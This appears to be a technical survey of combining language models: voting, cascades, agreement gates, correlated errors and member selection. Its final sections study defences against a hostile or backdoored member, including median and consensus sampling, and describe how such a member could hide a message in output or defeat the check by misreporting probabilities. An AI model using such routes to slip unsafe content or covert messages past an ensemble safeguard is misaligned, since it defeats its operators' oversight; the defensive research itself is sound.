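**The most confident model.** Rokon, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce*, combine three models that rate how relevant products are to searches at Walmart. If at least two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, the researchers say they use the most confident model, but their formula averages all three models' probabilities. The ensemble reached 89.96%, 0.70 points above its best member. When models return only text, confidence has to be estimated from a figure in the model's output or from agreement among its repeated answers. Neither is reliable when the other models disagree. In the *FORUM* tests, a model that kept repeating an answer the others contradicted was right only 33.3% of the time.

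*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares voting with a cascade that starts with the strongest model and uses weaker ones only when the strongest is uncertain. Voting beat the best single model by about one point on two of five tasks and did worse on the other three. The cascade gained 1.9 to 3.3 points on three tasks, 0.7 on the fourth and nothing on the fifth. The best settings differed between tasks, so each task needs its own trial questions for choosing them.

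The system in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), which diagnoses faults in wireless networks, sends a case to a person if a combined score for evidence and agreement is below 0.70, or if its final diagnosis contradicts the majority. The diagnosis was right in 96% of cases regardless of agreement, so the score identified difficult cases but did not reliably predict errors. Before paying people to review such cases, it is worth checking that they contain more mistakes than a random selection would.

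### Switching models when one contradicts itself

A gate can start with a single model and call a second only if needed. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, a program that divides a fixed number of samples equally among the models and starts with the strongest. If all the first model's answers are the same, the program accepts that answer and stops. Otherwise it samples the next model and applies the same check. If no model before the last is unanimous, it takes a weighted vote over all the answers. The vote gives more weight to models whose own answers agree and to models that did well on earlier questions.

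With two models and equal votes, stopping early is as accurate as always sampling both. If the first model gives the same answer 8 times, the second model's 8 samples can at most tie the vote, and ties go to the first model. With three models and 5 samples each, stopping early can reduce accuracy, because the other two models could have outvoted the first by 10 to 5.

Chen, Xun and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models from 2024, with a limit of 16 samples per question. ModelSwitch used an average of 9.2 samples on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which implies that the first model's samples all agreed on about 85% and 33% of the questions, respectively. Across six benchmarks, it saved 34% of the samples. On MathBench, a mathematics benchmark, ModelSwitch scored 79.7%, while 16 samples from a single model scored 75.3% for Gemini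 and 72.7% for GPT-4o mini. The paper also reports a lead of 10.2 points over the best single model on MMLU-Pro, but that result compares up to 15 samples from three models with one sample from the best model.

Switching relies on a model's repeated answers to show when it is wrong, and they do this less well on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that students in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini. The larger GPT-4.1 was no better on these questions. Agreement could still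 save samples, since stopping once the answers had settled used 60% fewer with no loss of accuracy.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same on only 35% of 48 questions. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy precaution, because a bias toward one letter then makes the answers disagree.

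### Deciding whether free-text answers agree

Matching answers for a vote or gate is harder with free text, because two correct summaries may share few words. One approach groups answers by meaning, for instance by putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then counts the votes for each group. Another leaves the decision to a judge model, as *PoTRE* does for questions about finance.

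A third approach measures similarity without forming groups. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, have several small models answer and compute each answer's average similarity to the others:

$$o_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

The program selects the answer with the highest average similarity. If that average is above a threshold, it returns the answer; otherwise, it calls a large model. The similarity can be a count of shared words, a comparison of embeddings, or a score from BLEURT, a small model trained to imitate human ratings of text. Embeddings and BLEURT worked better for most tasks, while counts of shared words were slightly better for very short answers.

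The large model in these tests was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the quality each method achieved with 40% of the large model's computation. The second column is a gate that uses one small model's token probabilities instead of agreement:

| Task | Agreement gate | Probability gate | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
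| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Soiffer and colleagues report results for the best combination of small models on each task, which somewhat favors their method. The method did worst on trivia, where answers are only a few tokens long and most of the small models were often wrong. The small models therefore disagreed on easy and hard questions alike, so their disagreement was little help in deciding when to call the large model.

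A weak model can be more useful for deciding when to call a larger model than for voting on the answer. In one translation test, Soiffer and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters only to check the output of one with 1.5 billion. Disagreement between the two models was a better signal of when to call a larger model than the 1.5-billion model's own probabilities were.

Similarity measures for free text can treat contradictory answers as the same and equivalent answers as different. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" differ by only one word and have close embeddings, but they contradict each other. A missing "not" or a misplaced decimal point can cause the same error. A short answer and a long one may reach the same conclusion but have a low similarity score. Grouping can also depend on which pair the program compares first, because "around 1990" fits with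 both "1990" and "1991", which conflict with each other. A judge model can handle many of these cases, but it may favor a fluent or familiar answer, and it adds another model that can be wrong.

Soiffer and colleagues expect similarity to work poorly for code, where changing one character can break a program. A better test is to run the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In creative writing, selecting by agreement may favor the most conventional text.

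For factual answers, it helps to ask each model to end with a short conclusion in a fixed format and to compare only those conclusions. Where that isn't possible, someone should read a sample of the pairs the program treated as equal and a sample of those it treated as different. If about 10% of the decisions are wrong, 200 pairs of each kind are enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly 4 percentage points.

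## Choosing members whose mistakes differ

Agreement between models is strong evidence that they are right only if they make mistakes independently. Two models that each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong would then both be wrong on only 4%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which weakens every method that relies on agreement, from CoRE's token filter to a vote on whole answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into two parts. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates of two models and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

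$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on 8.8% of questions. About 11% of the answers they agree on are wrong, nearly twice the share with independent errors.

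*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, using nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, though, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

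Kohli also converts the average correlation $\bar r$ between the errors of *k* models into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 71.8 for its best member. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy helped little, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

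### The error that remains with endless members

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far a vote can improve when its members share a hidden factor. For each question, member *j* gets a score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

*U* is the same for all members and represents how easy the question is, while $\xi_j$ is random variation specific to member *j*. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a draw falls below *x*. A member with accuracy $\alpha$ is wrong when its score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$.

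For a question with a given *U*, the members err independently with the same probability. With endlessly many members, the share that is wrong equals this probability, so the majority fails exactly when it is above one half. This happens when *U* is below $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{\rho}$, which gives the error rate of the vote:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

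These are the results for members that are each right 80% of the time:

| Hidden correlation $\rho$ | Two members both wrong | Ordinary correlation of their errors | Endless vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6.1% | 0.13 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 0.29 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 12.9% | 0.56 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1 | 20.0% |

The formula assumes yes-or-no questions with both answers equally common, and members with equal accuracies and equal correlations. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the answers beats the majority.

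The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate, but it can still come close when they are not. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on medical questions from the MedMCQA benchmark. The models had an average accuracy of 74.6% and an average hidden correlation of 0.55. For an unlimited number of such models, the formula gives an error rate of 18.6%. A majority vote of all 12 was wrong 18.9% of the time. The best model alone was wrong only 17.1% of the time, so a vote of average models would not have matched it, however many were added.

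The correlation in this formula applies to the hidden scores and differs from the one in Gorbett and Kohli's formulas. For the same data, it is larger than the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers. Entering 0.29 instead of 0.5 would lower the predicted error rate from 11.7% to 6%.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models had an average ordinary correlation of 0.53 and a hidden one of 0.78 on 330 mathematics problems from MATH500. The ordinary correlation implies that all the models fail together on 0.16% of the problems, and the hidden one implies 2.1%. They all failed on 5.2%, or 17 problems. So even with the right correlation, the hidden-factor model underestimates how often a large group fails together, although it fitted the 12 models of Turkmen and colleagues well.

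Error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, each model misses one question alone and all three miss the fourth. In another, each pair of models misses one question together and no model misses the fourth. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair's errors have zero correlation. But the majority is right on three questions in the first case and only one in the second.

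### Different developers, similar mistakes

One way to make members' mistakes differ is to combine models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this. It compares the wrong answers of many models and finds that those with shared characteristics make more similar errors. In an extreme case, two of Meta's Llama models, one of them an image-reading version based on a related text model, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But accurate models also agree more on their errors, even when they have little else in common, so the strongest candidates for an ensemble often make the most similar mistakes.

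Other measurements gave similar results. In Chen's tests of 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same developer's family and 0.46 between models in different families. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were closer, at 0.40 and 0.38. In a small check with three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that confident mistakes recurred across developers more often than the models' error rates alone would explain.

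Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families does much to reduce shared errors. They used 15 open models from five families and trained small classifiers to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both members accepted a false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the specific pair chosen mattered far more than whether its members came from different families.

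By the formula for shared errors, two models with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36 are both wrong on 9.8% of questions. Replacing one with an equally accurate model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the replacement has an error rate of 25%, both are wrong on 9.5% of questions, so nearly all the benefit is lost.

### Votes on Colombian law and bioengineering

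*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the majority would have been correct on about 98% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the difference to shared errors. Weak members probably contributed too, since every model had one vote and the least accurate scored 0.577. Three other models beat the vote, so a vote among the top four would have been a useful comparison.

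At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. The figure is weak support for this, because fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. Asking for free-text answers is a stricter test. When Chen asked science questions from GPQA without giving options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

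The share of questions that at least one member answers correctly is still a useful upper limit, because no vote can return a right answer that no member gave. But it is hard to reach that limit by choosing the right member for each question. In Chen's mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have scored 96.7 per cent. None of four routers, which choose a model for each question, clearly beat the best model. One router, a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time.

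The models in the Colombian study also resembled models of similar ability more than models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5 matched Gemini's choices more often than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, found a similar group of strong reasoning models from several developers on 359 bioengineering questions.

Ye and colleagues then tried every possible vote of three, five and seven models from a pool of 21, almost 138,000 combinations:

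| Members | Most accurate models | Best combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | – |
| 3 | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 91.1% | 92.2% |

The best five-model vote answered only nine more questions correctly than the best single model. Even that gain overstates the benefit, because Ye and colleagues chose the combination and scored it on the same questions. The combination included Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a very small model that may have been selected by chance.

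Some errors that models appear to share are faults in the test. Before calculating these scores, Ye and colleagues asked experts to review the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, and the experts wanted to revise or remove 16. The hardest questions on Colombian law included one about a resolution that the models had not received and another with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

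### Selecting members by the information they add

If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would simply be the most accurate models, as Turkmen and colleagues prove. For correlated errors, they start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one that gives the most new information about the right answer. When a model is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is right, the value of adding candidate *j* to the members *S* is

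$$\Delta(j) = I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

Here *Y* is the right answer, *X* stands for the models' answers and *E* for their errors. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes answers that the group already provides. The third corrects this penalty, which would otherwise be too large for models with related errors. For example, an exact copy of a member with an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.28 − 1 + 0.72, which is zero, as it should be.

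To combine the chosen members' answers, the program looks up which answer was usually right when the members gave the same pattern of answers on earlier questions. Turkmen and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, used 80% of them to choose members and fill the lookup table, and tested on the rest. The table gives the error rates at the group sizes where the method did best:

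| Benchmark | Best model alone | Most accurate group of the same size | Group chosen by information | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 5 of 12 models | 17.1% | 17.0% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| MMLU, 6 of 13 models | 15.1% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 17.1% |

The gains over the best model are about a point, and results varied by 0.7 to 0.8 points between random splits of the questions. Combining all thirteen models did poorly partly because of the lookup table, since thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers and only 8,000 MMLU questions were available to fill it. On MMLU, a simple majority vote of the six most accurate models was wrong 14.5% of the time, so a good part of the gain needs no special selection.

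On MedMCQA, the method first picked two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1. It then chose Qwen3-235B (77.4%) over the more accurate GPT-4o (80.4%), and later added models from Moonshot and Google. Hidden correlations between models were about 0.7 to 0.8 within model families and 0.4 to 0.5 across them. A version without the third term of the formula tended to select weak models that differed from the others, and did no better than the best single model. On film reviews, where the average correlation was 0.90, selection made little difference.

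### How much weaker a member can be

The UniTE paper advises combining models of similar strength, while the research on correlated errors favors models that differ. Chen reports that, when quality was equal, a more varied group of models did better than repeated answers from a single model. But a model often differs from the best one because it is worse.

When three models vote on yes-or-no questions, the vote is more accurate than the best model alone only if the other two outvote that model more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

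If errors are independent, and the best model has accuracy *a* and the other two have accuracy *b*, this condition becomes

$$\frac{b}{1-b} > \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

If the best model is 90% accurate, the others must be above 75%. That threshold falls to about 67% when the best model is at 80%, and to about 60% when it is at 70%. If errors are independent, the other models can therefore trail the best one by roughly 10 to 15 points.

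Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the vote corrects the best model's answer on 6.4% of questions and spoils it on 3.6%, so the vote is 92.8% accurate. Now suppose the two weaker models are both wrong on 12% of all questions, and the best model is right on half of those. Suppose also that they are both right while the best model is wrong on only 2% of all questions. The vote then corrects 2% and spoils 6%, so its accuracy falls to 86%.

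A gap of ten points in accuracy is therefore too large for most equal-weight ensembles of real models. This fits the results of Yun and colleagues, whose ensemble was less accurate than its better member when they added subjects with gaps of that size. Below about five points, differences in the models' mistakes deserve more attention than small differences in accuracy. These limits are rough, and the count of corrected and spoiled answers on trial questions should override them.

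### Auditing the reasoning where it divides

Another response to shared errors is to examine the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call their method AgentAuditor. It works on the written solutions of several agents, which are instances of a language model working on the same question:

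1. The program cuts each solution into short steps and represents each step by an embedding.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. Steps with similar embeddings share a branch, and a step that differs too much starts a new one.
3. At each point where the tree divides, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the first few steps of each branch. It checks facts, logic, unstated assumptions and the conditions of the problem, and chooses a branch.
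4. The program follows that branch to the next division, and so on to an answer. It can also keep several branches open, which guards against an early mistake by the auditor.

For example, if three agents divide a cost by the wrong number of people and one uses the right number, the auditor compares only that step. The three matching solutions count as one branch.

An auditor may still favor the branch with more supporters. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pairs of branches with known outcomes, including some where the majority was right and some where it was wrong, so that the number of supporters did not predict the correct choice.

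Across four systems of cooperating agents and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote on average. The results on GSM8K show where the gain came from:

| Method | Correct when the majority is right | Correct when only a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge model that reads whole solutions | 89.60% | 6.70% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.87% | 34.65% |
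| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% |

AgentAuditor gets 2.72% of the questions that the majority answers correctly wrong. At these rates, it increases the total number of correct answers if the minority is right on more than about four questions for every 100 that the majority gets right. It used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge and 2,046 for solving the problem again, because it reads only the parts that differ.

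The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller for stronger ones. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.4 to 0.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Some of the advantage over the judge may come from the auditor's training rather than the tree.

Auditing works only if at least one solution takes a different and correct path. If all the agents make the same mistake, the tree doesn't split at that point and auditing can't catch it, so the ensemble still needs members whose mistakes differ.

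### A procedure for choosing members

1. Collect at least 400 questions with known answers from the intended task, in the format the system will use. Set half of them aside.
2. Run every candidate on the other half. Check the answer key wherever all the models fail or most give the same wrong answer, and check some questions that all of them get right as well.
3. Record each model's accuracy. For each pair, count how often both are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. Compare the first count with the product of their error rates, which is what independence would produce.
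4. Calculate how often at least one candidate is right. If this is barely higher than the best model's accuracy, use that model alone.
5. Start with the best model and try adding pairs of models that are nearly as accurate and share few of its errors. For a vote, replay the stored answers and count how many the group corrects and how many it spoils. Merging tokens requires a new run, because it changes the text.
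6. Test the chosen group once on the questions set aside. A net gain smaller than about twice the square root of the number of changed results could be chance. With 20 answers corrected and 10 spoiled, the net gain is 10 and the threshold is about 11, so the group has not yet shown that it is better.

A check by Gorbett and colleagues can reveal some of the errors two models share, even when the correct answers are unknown. It gives each model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their rate of shared errors. The true rate can be much higher, because the check misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

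## Guarding against a faulty or hostile member

Trial questions reveal a model's ordinary mistakes, but they can miss a fault that appears only when a question contains a particular phrase. Nobody knows in advance which member has such a fault, so the merging rule has to limit every member's influence.

### Why averaging offers no protection

Suppose two models are sound and a third always returns harmful text. If a program samples whole answers from the equal-weight average of the three models, a third of the answers are harmful. Sampling from the average at each token is worse, because each token may come from a different model. Even a three-token answer has a 70% chance of including at least one token from the harmful model.

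Ensembles that rewrite answers are vulnerable too. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) tested a Mixture of Agents, a system in which some models propose answers and others combine them. A single deceptive model among seven eliminated the system's entire gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions. It also lowered accuracy by 53% on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages.

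*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of one model's distortion remains after the models' probabilities are merged. Suppose two models each give a token a probability of 0.01, and harmful training data then raises it to 0.50 in one of them. Averaging gives 0.255, which keeps half of the increase. The product rule gives at least 0.07, and taking the minimum gives 0.01 before rescaling.

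A consistency check doesn't help much if it compares each model with the average of all models, as the method of Zeng and colleagues does, because the hostile model is part of that average. Suppose the main model and one assistant both give "r" 0.9 and "u" nothing, while a hostile assistant gives "u" 1. With CoRE's standard filter, the choice of reference has these effects:

| | Mean as reference | Median as reference |
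|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of "r" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reference probability of "u" | 0.33 | 0 |
| Share of the sound assistant's "r" that passes the filter | 55% | 100% |
| Share of the hostile assistant's "u" that passes the filter | 26% | 14% |

Using the mean penalizes the sound assistant for disagreeing with the hostile one. Weighting by confidence makes this worse, because an attacker can make a model as confident as they like. If two sound models each have an entropy of 1.30 bits and a hostile one has 0.011, weights based on inverse entropy give the hostile model 98% of the total. CoRE limits this by guaranteeing the main model half the weight, but that helps the attacker if the main model is hostile.

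### The pointwise median

The median of three numbers is the middle one, so a single extreme value can't move it far. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply this to probabilities. For every possible answer, they take the median of the probabilities that the models give it, and then rescale the medians to add up to 1. Here is an example with two safe models and a hostile one that always returns the unsafe answer *u*:

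| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Median | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hostile model can neither insert *u* nor block *a* and *b*. Taking the minimum or the product instead would let it block every answer that the safe models give, by assigning each one a zero.

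The protection depends on how much the safe models overlap. For a set *S* of safe models, the overlap is

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_y \min_{i\in S} p_i(y)$$

It is 0.8 in the example, 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. If the safe models are in the majority, the median's chance of producing an answer from any unsafe set *U* satisfies

$$P_{\text{median}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{\sum_{i\in S} p_i(U)}{\Delta(S)}$$

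Here $p_i(U)$ is the chance that model *i* alone gives an answer from *U*. The proof uses the fact that, when most of the models are safe, the median for each answer lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. The upper bound implies that the medians of the unsafe answers add up to no more than the safe models' combined risk. The lower bound implies that the medians of all answers add up to at least $\Delta(S)$, so rescaling multiplies the risk by at most $1/\Delta(S)$. If each safe model in the example returned an unsafe answer to 1 in 10,000 questions, the median would return one to at most 2.5 in 10,000.

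For a single token, a program can compute all the medians directly. Whole texts have far too many possible answers for that, and Kalai and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from the median distribution. The bound also depends on how much the safe models overlap, which the operator can't measure without knowing which models are safe.

### Consensus sampling, line by line

Consensus sampling avoids both problems by sometimes returning no answer. The operator chooses *s*, the number of the *k* models they assume are safe, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts.

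1. The program picks one of the *k* models at random, with equal chances, and samples an answer *y* from it.
2. Every model computes the probability that it would have given *y*.
3. The program accepts *y* with a probability equal to the mean of the *s* smallest of these values divided by the mean of all *k*.
4. If it rejects *y*, it starts again from step 1. After *R* rejections it abstains.

An answer that all the models find equally likely always passes. One that only a single model finds likely almost never does. With the three models above and *s* = 2, one round works out as follows:

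| Answer | Mean of all three, which is also the chance of drawing it | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance | Chance that the round returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.267 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A round returns an answer 40% of the time, and that answer is never *u*. The program abstains on 60% of questions when *R* is 1, 36% when *R* is 2 and about 8% when *R* is 5.

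The method doesn't require aligning the models' tokens, since each model scores the finished text in its own tokens. It also doesn't require anyone to recognize an unsafe answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this essential for faults that can't be reliably found by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an image or a security hole planted in a long program.

### Why the risk stays bounded

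Let $m_k(y)$ be the mean of all *k* models' probabilities for *y*, and let $m_s(y)$ be the mean of the *s* smallest. The chance that one round returns *y* is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it:

$$m_k(y)\times\frac{m_s(y)}{m_k(y)} = m_s(y)$$

Adding this up over all answers gives *Z*, the chance that a round returns anything. The rounds are independent, so

$$P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R$$

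Now take any *s* of the models and call this set *S*. For every answer, the *s* smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from the models in *S*. The chance that one round returns something unsafe is therefore at most the average risk of the models in *S*. There are at most *R* rounds, which gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S} p_i(U)$$

This holds for every choice of *S*, including the *s* safest models. The bound does not depend on how the other models behave, and the safe models need not be a majority.

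The exact calculation shows that the multiplier also never exceeds 1/*Z*, however large *R* is. In the example, that limit is 2.5. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can match consensus sampling on both abstention and worst-case risk.

A safe majority is still needed to limit abstention. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the program abstains on at most $0.9^R$ of questions, whatever the third model does. When more of the models are safe, fewer of them have to overlap. If four out of five are safe, only two of those four need to overlap.

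### What the guarantee depends on

The bound is *R* times the safe models' own risk, so it is useful only if that risk is far below 1/*R*. At *R* = 5, a risk of one in a million grows to at most five in a million, but a risk of one in fifty could grow to one in ten.

A vote handles ordinary mistakes better than consensus sampling does. Suppose two sound models give the right option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the only wrong option the remainder, while a hostile model always gives the wrong one. With many rounds, consensus sampling returns the wrong option 27% of the time, compared with 43% for plain averaging over all three models and an average of 15% for the two sound models. A vote among the models' most probable answers would return the right option.

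The protection also depends on the choice of *s*. At *s* = *k* the method is the plain mixture. At *s* = 1 it requires all the models to agree, so a single hostile model can force it to abstain. Setting *s* too high removes the protection. For example, if two of three models are hostile and both always return *u*, a program with *s* = 2 accepts *u* three times out of four and cannot return anything else. Narang and colleagues warn that one party posing as several independent sources could create this kind of false agreement.

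Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against planted triggers than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

The proof also assumes that each model's output is drawn from the probabilities the program reads. A remote service under an attacker's control could always send *u* but report the same tiny probability for it as the safe models do. The two means in step 3 would then be equal, and the program would accept *u* every time. The operator should therefore run the models and draw tokens directly from their probabilities, which rules out most commercial services.

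Kalai and colleagues also limit how much secret information an attacker can pass through an answer. The outcome is the same as if the safe models alone had written *R* answers and the other models could only influence which one, if any, was returned. That choice carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or 2 bits at *R* = 3. The limit applies to each question separately, so leaks can add up over many questions.

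### A small test with images

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up card number in images that looked just as ordinary. The program assumed two safe sources out of three:

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with hidden content |
|---|---|---|
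| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, *R* = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, *R* = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, *R* = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, *R* = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three was hostile. With only 30 prompts, the zeros are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 12%.

The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. In that case *Z* is 0.5, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6%. The observed rates fit this, with some luck at *R* = 4. The test doesn't show what happens when the safe models differ.

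### Good models overlap little on long texts

Two good models rarely write the same long text, even when they agree on its content. Suppose two safe models differ only in their taste for two equally good phrasings. One picks the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other 40%, independently at each opportunity. With a third, hostile model that gives zero probability to everything they write, the overlap shrinks and the number of rounds grows like this:

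| Choices of phrasing in the text | Overlap of the safe models | Rounds needed to abstain on fewer than 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 104 |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a billion | More than 20 billion |

More rounds take more time and weaken the guarantee. At *R* = 104, the guarantee allows about a hundred times the safe models' risk before the limit of 1/*Z* applies.

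Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that real models adapt. Once a text follows one punctuation convention, a good model tends to continue it, even if it would otherwise use another, so small differences don't necessarily accumulate as they do in this example.

In an independent test, Narang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) to end each answer with a joke, the desired behavior, and to begin it with a word specific to that copy, the unwanted behavior. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 attempts each. The copies almost never started an answer the same way, so they had practically no complete answers in common. The experimenters also used the strictest setting, which assumes only one safe model.

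Short or tightly constrained outputs are less affected. For a yes-or-no decision, overlap means agreement on the decision, and a chemical formula or a factual identification leaves little room for different wording. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems to overlap. For instance, several large models could each supply a short hint to a small trusted model, which would write the answers. Because the same small model writes them all, the texts should resemble each other more. The operator can also multiply every acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention much rarer but weakens the risk bound by the same factor.

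### Requiring agreement at each token

A program can also apply a robust rule to each token instead of to the whole answer. Narang and colleagues use a quorum, which takes the *q*-th largest of the models' probabilities for each token. With three models and *q* = 2, this is the median.

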